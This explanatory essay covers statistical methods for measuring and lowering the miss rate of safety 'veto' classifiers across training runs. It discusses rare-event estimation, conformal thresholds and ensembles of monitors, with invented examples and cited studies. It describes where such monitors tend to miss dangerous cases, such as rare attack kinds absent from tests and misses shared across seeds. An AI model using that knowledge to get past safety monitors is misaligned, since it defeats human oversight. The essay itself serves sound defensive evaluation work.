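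| Runs trained | Share of future runs covered, at 95% confidence | Chance that the next run is worse than all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | up to 25% |
| 5 | 55% | up to 17% |
| 10 | 74% | up to 9% |
| 20 | 86% | up to 5% |
| 59 | 95% | up to 1.7% |
| 299 | 99% | up to 0.3% |

For recipe A, this means at least 74% of future runs should have twelve misses or fewer on the same 2,000 cases. For recipe B, the limit is four misses. Covering 95% of future runs takes 59 runs, and a larger test set doesn't reduce that number.

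Those limits apply to miss counts on this test set. To also cover true rates, the developer can allot half of the 5% error to the choice of runs and divide the other half among the ten runs' upper bounds. Then at least 69% of recipe A's future runs have true rates below about 1.3%. For recipe B, the limit is about 0.7%. These figures are much weaker than the fitted model's because they don't rely on any assumption about the distribution's shape.

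The same algebra applies when each run either succeeds or fails. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied a low-compute way of training image classifiers to resist altered inputs. Partway through training, resistance to strong attacks can collapse almost to zero while ordinary accuracy rises. This happened in two of four runs without protection and in none of four runs with Pan's guard, which resets the weights to a running average when resistance drops on held-out images. Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

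The counts are weak evidence even as a comparison. If the guard had no effect and two of the eight runs were bound to collapse, both would be among the four unguarded runs 21% of the time. Pan has better evidence from one seed that began to collapse. A guard that reacted at the first abnormal reading rescued the run, while one with a higher threshold reacted one pass through the data later and failed. Comparing two runs from the same seed shows more about how the guard works than a few extra successes would, but it doesn't show how often the guard will fail.

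Two of recipe A's ten runs had seven or more misses. If a developer counts those runs as failures, the 95% interval for the recipe's failure rate is 2.5% to 56%.

### Comparing two recipes

When a few runs show no significant difference between two training methods, there may have been too few runs to detect one, yet researchers often conclude that the methods perform equally well. Knopov and Shvai recommend an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and declares the methods equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. This keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence at about 5%.

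If the two methods are in fact equal, the number of runs needed per method for an 80% chance of passing is about

2 × τ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² ÷ δ²

where τ is the standard deviation of the scores between runs. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many runs.

The main example is Knopov's earlier study of two ways to train an image model. Each method had two runs, and the average AUC for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones differed by 0.006 between the methods. The test did not establish equivalence within a margin of 0.01. With τ at 0.0080, it had only about a 3% chance of doing so even if the methods were identical. The formula gives 11 runs per method, or 12 with a correction for small samples. If the true difference were the observed 0.006, about 42 would be needed.

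Two runs per method give a very poor estimate of τ. Under normal assumptions, the data were compatible with needing anywhere from 4 to about 430 runs. Knopov and Shvai therefore suggest a pilot of four to six runs per method, followed by a fresh experiment of the size the formula gives. They tried this on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. With five pilot runs per method, the full procedure established equivalence 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%, because two-thirds of the pilots underestimated the number of runs needed. Using an upper confidence limit for the pilot variance raised the success rate to 78–80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

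For the invented recipes, showing that the average miss rates are within 0.05 percentage points of each other, or one miss in 2,000, would take nearly 150 runs of each, almost entirely because of recipe A's variation. Even then, A and B could pass the test for equivalence although A's bad runs are far worse than any of B's. Knopov and Shvai warn that if a small share of runs fails outright, small experiments will often contain no failures and will lead to findings of equivalence too often. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none from the worst 5% of seeds.

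The number of runs needed also depends on the choice of measure. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of small game-playing agent with 30 seeds each. Detecting a 10-point gap in their success rates would take 11 pairs of runs. Detecting a 10-point gap in the share of runs that passed a threshold for having learned the task would take 93 pairs, because 76% of the variation in that pass-or-fail result was noise from the test. Replaying the same saved agents changed the result for 8 of 30 runs.

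The number of misses in each run of a veto model is more informative than the number of runs with no misses, because chance often decides whether a good checkpoint has no misses or one.

### More runs or more test cases?

A developer who has already chosen one frozen checkpoint should use almost all of the evaluation budget on test cases. More training runs would produce different checkpoints, and their results can help estimate the chosen checkpoint's error rate only through a fitted distribution such as the beta-binomial.

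The best way to estimate a recipe's average more precisely depends on whether more of the variation comes from differences between runs or from the finite test set. Recipe A's miss count has a variance of 15.8, of which at most 2.4 comes from the finite test set. Even unlimited test cases would narrow the confidence interval for its average by only about 8%, whereas doubling the number of runs would narrow it by 29%. Recipe B's runs hardly differ, so adding test cases would help more than adding runs. If B's runs all miss the same few cases, more runs would add almost no information.

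Costs matter as well. Zhou and colleagues derive how many times to repeat each problem for the greatest precision on a fixed budget. If the run takes the place of the problem and the test case takes the place of the repeat, their formula gives the best number of cases per run:

n = √[(average of m × (1 − m) ÷ σ²) × (cost of training a run ÷ cost of testing one case)]

Here m is a run's true miss rate. For recipe A, the first ratio is about 356. If training a run costs as much as testing 10,000 cases, the best test size is about 1,900 cases. If it costs as much as testing a million, the best size is about 19,000. But in the second situation, testing 2,000 cases per run and spending the savings on more runs would widen the interval by only 7%. The formula assumes fresh cases for each run. When all runs share a test set, the developer pays for labelling each case only once, but the random error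 from the choice of cases no longer averages out across runs.

Claims about the worst runs mainly need more runs, because ten runs cover only 74% of future ones, however thoroughly the developer tests each. To support claims about new kinds of danger, developers need more varied test cases. Reveron-Fonseca found that estimating the gap between the two agents to within 5 points took 21 pairs of runs on a fixed set of 64 game maps, but 178 pairs if the estimate had to apply to new maps. No number of runs would have been enough to estimate the simpler agent's average success rate on new maps this precisely, because 64 maps were too few. A veto model tested on 80 attack templates has the same problem, since training it with another hundred seeds would not show how it handles a new template.

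## How can very rare errors be measured without millions of test cases?

Ruling out a miss rate of 0.001% by direct testing takes about 300,000 dangerous cases without a miss. Collecting them is even harder when they are rare, as Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, found when it built a filter for a story-writing model. The filter had to reject any continuation in which someone gets hurt. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes four versions of the filter, three of them trained partly on deliberate attacks. Each version's threshold was so strict that it rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This hardly affected the stories, because the model could generate another continuation.

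Contractors labelled 100,033 random continuations, each at least twice, and found 2,447 with an injury. Three versions of the filter each missed two of these and the fourth missed three, so even with this many labels, the best and worst versions differed by only one case.

The paper estimates a failure rate of 3.0 in 100,000 for the version trained without attacks and 2.2 in 100,000 for the one trained on all of them. These rates are the share of accepted continuations that contain an injury, not miss rates, and they are low partly because only 2.4% of the generator's continuations contained one. Each version had a miss rate of 2 in 2,447, or 0.08%, with a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.01% to 0.30%.

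Both versions missed two cases, so the gap between 3.0 and 2.2 comes almost entirely from weighting. In use, the generator keeps trying until the filter accepts a continuation, so even a prompt whose continuations are usually rejected normally ends with an accepted one. Such prompts are underrepresented among the accepted cases in the test. To correct for this, Ziegler and colleagues generated 100 new continuations of each accepted case's prompt and weighted the case by 1 divided by the share that the filter accepted, which gave weights from 1 to 100.

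Their bootstrap intervals ran from 0 to 7.0 and from 0 to 5.6 in 100,000, and they thought both were too narrow. A bootstrap can resample only the misses the test found, and this test could easily have left out a few with large weights. With about 100,000 prompts, one more miss with a weight of 100 would have added roughly 100 in 100,000, over thirty times the estimate.

### Drawing more cases where misses are likely

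Importance sampling uses weights to make a test more efficient. The tester draws cases from a proposal, a distribution with more of the cases likely to cause misses, and then weights each miss to undo the change:

estimated miss rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ miss(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

The sum runs over the n cases drawn. Here miss(x) is 1 if case x is a miss and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of case x in the distribution of interest, and q(x) is its probability in the proposal distribution.

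Suppose that 1% of dangerous cases in the invented example are attacks written in a code, and that the checkpoint from run 1 of recipe A misses 5% of these and nothing else. Its true miss rate is 0.05%, so a test on 2,000 random dangerous cases had a 37% chance of finding no misses. The developer now tests 1,000 coded attacks and 1,000 other dangerous cases.

| Invented cases | Share of distribution | Share of test | Weight | Misses | Weight × misses |
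|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded attacks | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 | 1 |
| Others | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the total of 1 by 2,000 gives 0.05%, which is the true rate. The standard error is about 0.007 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for 2,000 random cases, so this test is as precise as one with about 100,000 random cases. But the developer has to know that coded attacks make up 1% of the distribution. If they make up 5%, the true miss rate is five times the estimate.

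The ideal proposal distribution would contain only misses, in their natural proportions. Nobody can build it, because doing so requires knowing the failure rate that the tester wants to estimate (*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020). Learning an approximation takes many examples of failure.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, learned one for school arithmetic problems. They replaced the names and numbers in nine problems with variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three fairly small language models. The errors were highly concentrated. On one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

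Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which starts with all values of each variable equally likely. After each batch of answers, it raises the probability of values that appeared in wrongly answered problems. After ten batches, they mixed the resulting distribution with the original one. If the original distribution makes up 10% of the mixture, no importance weight can exceed 10.

On one problem, the estimated error rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a difference that an ordinary test of a few thousand questions would not detect. Most standard errors were around 1% of the estimate. In the best case, the method needed 1/156 as many answers as random sampling for the same precision, but the median reduction was only 4.6-fold among the 17 model-problem pairs tested with the most votes per answer and the lightest mixing.

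Even that may be optimistic for a veto model. Kim and colleagues report savings only for the best settings, and only where the 99% intervals contained the true rate in 98% to 100% of repeated trials. They could check this because they had simulated a billion answers. They also excluded pairs with too few errors to learn from. For pairs with no errors, they give only the ordinary exact bound, 0.00053%. If a veto model had no known misses, the cross-entropy method would have nothing to start from.

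### When the proposal overlooks a kind of failure

Suppose the checkpoint from run 1 also misses 10% of attacks in a rare language, which make up another 1% of the distribution. Its true miss rate is then 0.15%. A developer who suspects only coded attacks, and draws all 2,000 cases from them, would find about 100 misses with a weight of 0.01 each. The estimate would be 0.05%, with a 95% interval of 0.04% to 0.06%. The developer could not tell from the data that this estimate leaves out two-thirds of the misses.

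The same thing can happen even when the proposal covers every failure in principle. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a system that fails when a normally distributed number is too high or too low, with a proposal centred on the high failures. If failure means being more than three standard deviations from the mean, the true rate is 0.27%. After 10,000 draws, the estimate would be about 0.135%, half the true rate, with a standard error of only 2% of the estimate. The chance that even one of those draws lands among the low failures is about one in 100,000. As the follow-up paper *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) explains, the results look just as they would if the set of failures were smaller.

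Mixing in ordinary cases helps less than it may seem. If 200 of the developer's 2,000 cases come from the original distribution, there is still an 82% chance that none is a missed attack in the rare language. If one is, its weight of 10 adds half a percentage point to the estimate, making it far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make estimates unstable even as the test finds more failures.

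Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the probability of failure. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, then measure the probability that an input falls in that region. The bound is guaranteed only if pushing an input further in the harmful direction never undoes a failure. Text inputs can't be ordered this way, so the guarantee is unlikely to carry over to a veto model that reads text.

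### Learning from weaker versions

Models that fail more often can supply the missing examples of failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested simulated humanoids that had learned to stand in almost 300,000 training episodes. The median of five such agents fell only once per 110,000 episodes, so a random test of 300,000 episodes would have had a 7% chance of finding no falls.

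Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict the chance of a fall from an agent's starting posture and stage of training. They used records from earlier in training, when the agents fell more often. To find a failure, they drew many postures and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. The median agent fell after 33 episodes.

To estimate the failure rate, the researchers sampled each posture in proportion to its natural probability times the square root of its predicted risk, then reweighted the results to correct for this. The square root gives the lowest variance when the same posture only sometimes leads to a fall. This method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The reduction is much smaller than for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind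 of failure.

Uesato and colleagues argue that if the predictor had neglected some failures, the estimates would have varied wildly. A later proof by Arief and colleagues shows that a single test can hide such variation. But Uesato and colleagues repeated their tests and compared the estimates with a rate measured over 20 million random episodes, which is much better evidence. They concede that the method fails if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. For a veto model, checkpoints saved earlier in the same run would be a natural choice of weaker versions, but these experiments don't show whether their misses predict those of the final checkpoint.

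### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For a veto model, the steps can be falling scores L₁, L₂ and so on, ending at the threshold below which a dangerous case slips through:

miss rate = P(score < L₁) × P(score < L₂, given score < L₁) × … × P(score < threshold, given score < last level)

The tester might start with 1,000 random dangerous cases and set L₁ so that a tenth of them score below it. The tester discards the other 900, copies the remaining 100 until there are 1,000 again, and makes small random changes to the copies. The changes must keep every score below L₁ and otherwise preserve the original distribution. The tester then sets L₂ so that a tenth of the new cases score below it. Reaching the threshold after six steps would imply a miss rate of one in a million. If the copies were independent,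 the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 18 million cases to be that precise.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested this approach for measuring filters like theirs, but it is difficult to use with text. Changing a word can make a dangerous request harmless, so someone would have to check the labels of the altered cases.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared four estimators on language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a random input making a particular token the model's top choice for the next token. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion direct samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

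Two importance-sampling methods searched possible texts but often found no input that triggered the event, so they estimated its probability as zero. A third method recombined parts of the models' activations, the numbers computed inside the network, as if the parts were independent. It tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method also worked on activations. Its estimates were centred closest to the truth, but its errors varied more from token to token than the third method's.

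Splitting was the best method, or tied for best, when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the method that overestimated did better when underestimates counted much more. A developer deciding whether to deploy a veto model is closer to the second situation, but an estimate that is too high by an unknown factor is still not an upper bound. Splitting also depended on a distribution fitted to the activations, and some of the activations it reached may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification.

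Other recent methods estimate the chance that one fixed prompt leads a language model to a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling for this. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift their sampling towards partial answers that seem likely to become harmful. Such methods could help with a veto model that writes out its reasoning, since its verdict on the same case may vary.

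### Extrapolating from near misses

Even a test without a miss contains information about how close the veto model came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this kind of information to forecast failures of chatbots. For each query they find p, the probability that the model produces a given harmful output, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that for many distributions, the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line at the top end:

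ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

One method fits the line ln S = ax + b to the ten highest scores, where S is the fraction of queries that score above x. Extending the line to S = 1/n gives x = −(ln n + b) ÷ a, the score that about one query in n should exceed.

The same idea could apply to the scores of run 1 in the invented example. Suppose that on a logarithmic scale its lowest score was 3 units above the threshold, and that near the low end the share of cases below a given score falls tenfold for every 2 units the score drops. The line then puts the share below the threshold at 1/2,000 × 10^(−1.5), or about 0.0016%. This is almost a hundred times lower than the 0.15% bound from the clean result, but the improvement depends entirely on the line staying straight where there are no data.

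Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, though mostly for very small probabilities. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose probability exceeds a set level, which is closer to a miss rate. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven.

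The test queries and the later ones came from the same distribution, but a small test can still lack a rare kind of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the line then describes only the common kinds, so the forecast can be far too low. In its tests with toxic prompts from real users, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small part and a large part, forecast the highest scores in the large part from the small one, and adjust the weights to reduce the squared error of the forecast. This training can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. In a game where the model had to protect a password, one version of the training raised the highest leak probability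 from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They prevented this by using only corrections that would lower a risk score.

With this safeguard, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, which means the error itself fell about eightfold. The worst leak probability also fell. In a navigation task with rare traps, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as from training the agent to perform better. A gentler version reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. However, the new test inputs were of the same kinds as the training inputs, so the results don't show that a model would become predictable on a kind of attack left out of training. The fine-tuning also produces a new checkpoint, which needs its own tests.

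### What can a developer reuse after retraining?

The table is an inference from how the methods work, not a published result.

| Method | Reusable on the next run | To repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Labelled cases and their weights | All verdicts, and the search for a good proposal if misses have moved |
| Failure predictor | The old predictor, as a rough proposal | Training the predictor on the new run's early checkpoints |
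| Multilevel splitting | The starting cases and the rules for changing them | All the levels, because they depend on the checkpoint's scores |
| Tail extrapolation | Labelled cases | The scores and the fitted line |

In importance sampling, a case's weight depends on the two distributions and not on the model. A developer can therefore run a new checkpoint on the old cases and get an estimate that is right on average, as long as the proposal covers every kind of dangerous case and none of the test cases have entered the training data. But the estimate may be much less precise. Suppose the next run of recipe A catches every coded attack and misses 0.1% of the others. The proposal that worked well for run 1 would then be worse than random sampling, because the old test, with 1,000 of the others, has a 37% chance of finding no miss, compared with 14% for 2,000 random cases.

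Published evidence on reusing past failures as test cases is mixed. Uesato and colleagues replayed the starting postures that had made each humanoid agent fall during training. For the median agent, this found a failure after about 10,000 episodes instead of 110,000, but for one of the five agents it found no failures, although that agent still fell from other postures. Even the most closely related chatbots that Chang and colleagues trained did not share all their reliable failures, though they shared most of them.

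Ziegler and colleagues tested each version of their filter on attacks that contractors had written against the others. Attacks written against the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, but the final version resisted attacks written against earlier versions. The versions differed in their training data as well as their random choices, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a seed. It does show that a new checkpoint can pass a test built from old failures and still have gaps that a fresh search would find. Contractors with a tool that suggested word changes took an average of 26 minutes to find each failure in the final version and 13 minutes in the version trained without attacks.

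## Can choosing, recalibrating or combining runs make the miss rate dependable?

A developer who has trained several runs can keep the best one, reset each run's threshold, or deploy several runs together. Keeping the run with the fewest misses helps only if the runs' true miss rates differ. In the invented example, the developer would keep a recipe A run with no misses, such as run 1, or one of the two recipe B runs that had one miss each.

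Under the beta-binomial model, choosing a clean run of recipe A instead of a random one lowers the expected true miss rate from 0.12% to 0.018%. A few runs are usually enough to get one that isn't bad. If a fifth of seeds produce a bad run, the chance that three runs are all bad is 0.8%.

Recipe B's counts are consistent with a true miss rate of 0.12% in every run. If that is the true rate, the chosen run is no better than the others, and its observed rate of 0.05% is less than half its true rate because of selection bias. Among ten such runs with independent errors, the best would average 0.4 misses in 2,000 cases, compared with 2.4 for a run picked at random, and there would be a 61% chance that at least one run had no misses.

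Choosing the best run also makes the usual upper bound on the miss rate unreliable. Finding no misses in 2,000 cases normally supports a 95% upper bound of 0.15%. But if ten runs all had that true rate, the chance that at least one would show no misses is 40%, compared with 5% for a single run. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among the ten runs raises the bound to 0.26%.

Testing the chosen checkpoint on 2,000 fresh cases would bring the bound back to 0.15% if it had no misses. The test would also expose a lucky choice, since a run of recipe B with a true rate of 0.12% would have a 9% chance of again having no misses, compared with about 77% for run 1 of recipe A. Each set of fresh cases can be used this way only once, because trying several candidates on the same set would bring back the selection bias.

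### What choosing among 100 seeds gained

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured the benefit of choosing among seeds. Their probes were small classifiers that used a language model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each probe design with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on validation data, and measured its error on separate test prompts.

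The chosen seed had a lower test error than the seed with the median validation error, by 0.008 on average across designs but by only 0.003 for the median design. The choice of design mattered far more. With median seeds, the test error was 0.025 for the best design and 0.064 for a simple linear one.

The validation data included only two of the nine kinds of prompt in the test, so it could not show which seeds would do well on the other seven. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the chosen one, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might narrow the gap. Some of the gap must be luck, though, because picking the lowest of 100 test errors favors seeds that happened to do well on that data. Their weighted error counts a false block on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, so these figures don't show how much the choice of seed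 changed the number of misses.

The same bias affected their automated search through about 2,500 probe designs. They believe much of the early improvement on validation data came from lucky seeds. The resulting designs improved less on test data than on validation data. Training several seeds of each design before scoring it reduced the problem.

### Resetting the threshold for each run

Two runs may rank cases in the same order but miss different numbers of them because one gives lower scores throughout. Setting each run's threshold from its own scores removes this difference. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, describe a way to do this with a guaranteed miss rate. They designed it for systems that warn drivers and robot operators of danger, but it works for any model that produces a score.

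For a veto model, the developer scores n dangerous cases that were not in the training data and sets the threshold just below the lowest score. The method assumes that these calibration cases and the next dangerous case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The next case is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. It ranks lowest, and so falls below the threshold, with probability 1/(n + 1). If the developer raises the threshold enough to let k calibration cases through, the probability of a miss becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1).

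This probability is an average over new cases and over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The developer has only one calibration set, and the true miss rate of the threshold it produces may be well above that average. The table shows how far above it can be with 2,000 calibration cases.

| Calibration cases let through | Average miss rate | Rate that 5% of calibration sets would exceed |
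|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 0.31% |

The last column matches the one-sided 95% bounds for tests with zero, one and two misses. Conformal calibration therefore gets no extra information from the data, and its number is lower because its guarantee is weaker.

Luo and colleagues say that about 30 dangerous examples are enough to guarantee a miss rate of 5%. The average rate with 30 examples is 3.2%, but 21% of calibration sets would produce a threshold with a true rate above 5%. They also say a conventional guarantee needs a number of examples proportional to one divided by the square of the rate, but that figure comes from a general-purpose bound that is very loose for rates near zero. For a rate of 0.1%, the conformal guarantee, which covers only the average, takes 999 dangerous examples with no misses. Having 95% confidence that the true rate is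 no higher than 0.1% takes 2,995, so the conformal method reduces the number of examples by only a factor of three.

They acknowledge that their guarantee allows failures to be correlated. Such correlation matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. The operator of a veto model is in the company's position, because a badly placed threshold affects all of the operator's traffic.

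With n calibration cases, the method can't guarantee an average rate below 1/(n + 1), because the data don't show how far below the lowest calibration score the next dangerous case might fall. Guaranteeing 0.01% takes 9,999 cases. With fewer, the method blocks everything. Luo and colleagues prove that this isn't just a weakness of their algorithm. Any rule that relies only on the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of t for every possible distribution must have

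false-block rate ≥ 1 − (n + 1) × t

With 2,000 calibration cases and a target of 0.01%, the veto model would have to block at least 80% of acceptable cases.

Even with enough calibration cases, a low miss rate can bring many false alarms. In a test with a robot gripper, lowering the target miss rate from 10% to 5% raised false alarms from 4% to 11% of successful grasps. The guarantee on misses holds however bad the model is. When Luo and colleagues replaced the model's scores with random numbers, the system still met its targets for misses, but it raised false alarms 90% to 95% of the time.

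Lowering a bad run's threshold reduces its misses but increases its false blocks. To catch all twelve cases that run 8 of the invented recipe A missed, the developer would have to set the threshold below the lowest score among those cases. If 30% of acceptable cases scored higher than that, the run would block that 30% too.

Deploying the recalibrated run with the fewest false blocks favours runs whose threshold is too high by chance, so the chosen run again needs a test on fresh dangerous cases. The guarantee also fails if attackers change their methods after the calibration, because exchangeability no longer holds.

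### Letting any one of several runs veto

If several runs check every action and any one of them can block it, a dangerous case gets through only when all of them miss it. Let ε be the share of a recipe's runs that miss a particular case. Two runs with independent seeds both miss it with probability ε², so

joint miss rate = average of ε² = (average of ε)² + variance of ε

with the averages and the variance taken over all dangerous cases. Squaring a single run's miss rate gives only the first term. The second term grows when some cases are much harder than others, and for rare misses it is usually far larger.

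Suppose every possible run of recipe B misses the same one of the 2,000 cases, and 10% of runs miss each of fourteen others. A single run then has 1 + 14 × 0.1 = 2.4 expected misses, as in the invented data. A pair has 1 + 14 × 0.01 = 1.14. The table compares this with two other patterns with the same single-run average.

| Invented pattern | One run | Two runs | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs miss one case, and 10% miss each of 14 others | 2.4 | 1.14 | 1.014 |
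| 10% of runs miss each of 24 cases | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| All 2,000 cases are equally hard | 2.4 | 0.003 | 0.000003 |

In the first pattern, adding runs never brings the expected number of misses below one, because some misses persist across seeds and extra runs remove only those that occur with some seeds but not others.

A developer can estimate the benefit of combining two runs from existing records by counting the cases that both runs in each pair missed. Given the invented miss counts, the average number of shared misses across the 45 pairs must be between 0 and 0.5 for recipe A and between 0 and 1.8 for recipe B, so recipe A, the less stable of the two, may gain more from combining runs. Pairing also reduces the risk of depending on a bad run. If a fifth of seeds produce a bad run, the chance that both runs in a pair are bad is 4%.

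Adding vetoes increases false blocks. If each of two runs falsely blocks 1% of acceptable cases, the pair falsely blocks between 1% and 2%, depending on the overlap. A single run with a lower threshold would also have fewer misses and more false blocks, with half the computing. A fair comparison is therefore between the pair and a single run at the same false-block rate.

The developer also can't multiply the two runs' upper bounds to claim a joint miss rate below 0.15% × 0.15%. Both runs were clean on the same 2,000 cases, but they could still miss the same kind of attack, one that the test lacks. If the developer tests the pair as one system, the clean result supports a bound of 0.15%, the same as for one run.

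### Why a different kind of model may help more

Engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams each write a version. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review this work and conclude that we can't assume versions fail independently. They distinguish between letting teams differ naturally and forcing them to differ, for example by requiring different programming languages. Training more seeds of one recipe is like the natural approach. Forced diversity for a veto model could mean a different base model, different training data or a different kind of input.

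If a second recipe's runs miss a case with probability η, the joint miss rate of one run from each recipe is

average of ε × η = (average of ε) × (average of η) + covariance of ε and η

If the cases that are hard for one recipe tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair has a lower joint miss rate than it would if failures were independent. According to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, using diverse methods makes simultaneous failures less likely. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that relying on a single method is the worst case even when the covariance isn't negative. However, when one recipe is much better than the other, a mixed pair can have a higher joint miss rate than two runs of the better recipe, though not a higher one than two runs of the worse recipe.

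Suppose recipe C has the same pattern of misses as recipe B over the same fifteen cases, except that its runs always miss a different case. Combining one run of each would give 0.1 + 0.1 + 13 × 0.01 = 0.33 expected misses, compared with 1.14 for two runs of B. Real models may share more of their misses. Even the least closely related of the chatbots that Chang and colleagues trained shared more than half of their reliable failures, though all had the same safety training.

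In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested a combination of different kinds of model: a linear probe on the activations of the chatbot it protected, and two separate language models of different sizes, fine-tuned as safety classifiers. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To make the comparison fair, they set each system's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

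Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone or averaging the two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's were. Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weight for each pair on the test set, which favours every pair over the single models. This bias is probably small for the probe and larger classifier, because equal weights did almost as well.

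This supports combining different kinds of model, but it doesn't test a rule that lets either model veto. When scores are averaged, a confident "acceptable" from one model can cancel a "dangerous" from the other. The correlation also covers scores on all the attacks, not just the misses.

Cunningham and colleagues' production version is even further from a system in which any one model can veto a request. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier, so a dangerous case that the probe scores low never gets a second check. This system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. An earlier system without the probe had five in 569,000. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up one or none 48% of the time, even if the attempts were independent, so the comparison doesn't show that the new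 system is more robust.

### Correcting a fine-tuned guard with a probe

A second model can also correct the first model's verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained a probe on a guard model's activations to estimate the probability that the guard's verdict is wrong. If that probability is above one half, the system reverses the verdict, so the probe can remove a block as well as add one.

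In one experiment, they fine-tuned the guard model Llama-Guard-3 on 480 examples with five seeds, then fitted a probe to each run. They required a miss rate of at most 23.95% and a false-block rate of at most 6.92%. The test set had 573 unsafe and 2,247 safe items, labelled by a language model. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| System | Misses | False blocks | Met both limits |
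|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 135 | 105 | Yes |
| Original guard with probe | 124 | 73 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned guard, five seeds | 85 to 113 | 147 to 190 | 1 of 5 |
| Fine-tuned guard with probe, five seeds | 119 on average | 73 on average | 5 of 5 |

The probe reduced the standard deviation of the fine-tuned guard's miss rate across seeds from 1.9 percentage points to 0.4. A likely reason is that the probe is a linear model, and so much less sensitive to the seed than the guard.

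The corrected runs averaged more misses than the worst uncorrected run. However, they had fewer than half as many false blocks. That trade-off may suit a moderation service, but a developer whose main concern is catastrophic misses might prefer any of the five uncorrected runs. The original guard also met the limits on this test set without fine-tuning.

On a smaller test with 47 unsafe items, one of the five corrected runs failed by one item. Sandoval and Topcu ran the fine-tuning experiment for only one simulated change in traffic, and its miss rates of around 20% are far too high for a model meant to veto catastrophic actions.

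### Learning how to combine the verdicts

A developer can use data to decide which patterns of verdicts should lead to a block, instead of letting any one model veto. Salako, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Assessment of Bayes-"sub"optimal Binary Machine Learning Classifier Risk*, studied such rules for diagnosing pneumonia and finding defects in concrete. In theory, the best rule minimizes the expected loss from errors, but they found that limited training and validation data and the relative severity of the two kinds of error all restrict how well a combination works and how much confidence it deserves. Combinations they call "smoothed" consistently had the lowest risk, particularly when one kind of error was much worse than the other.

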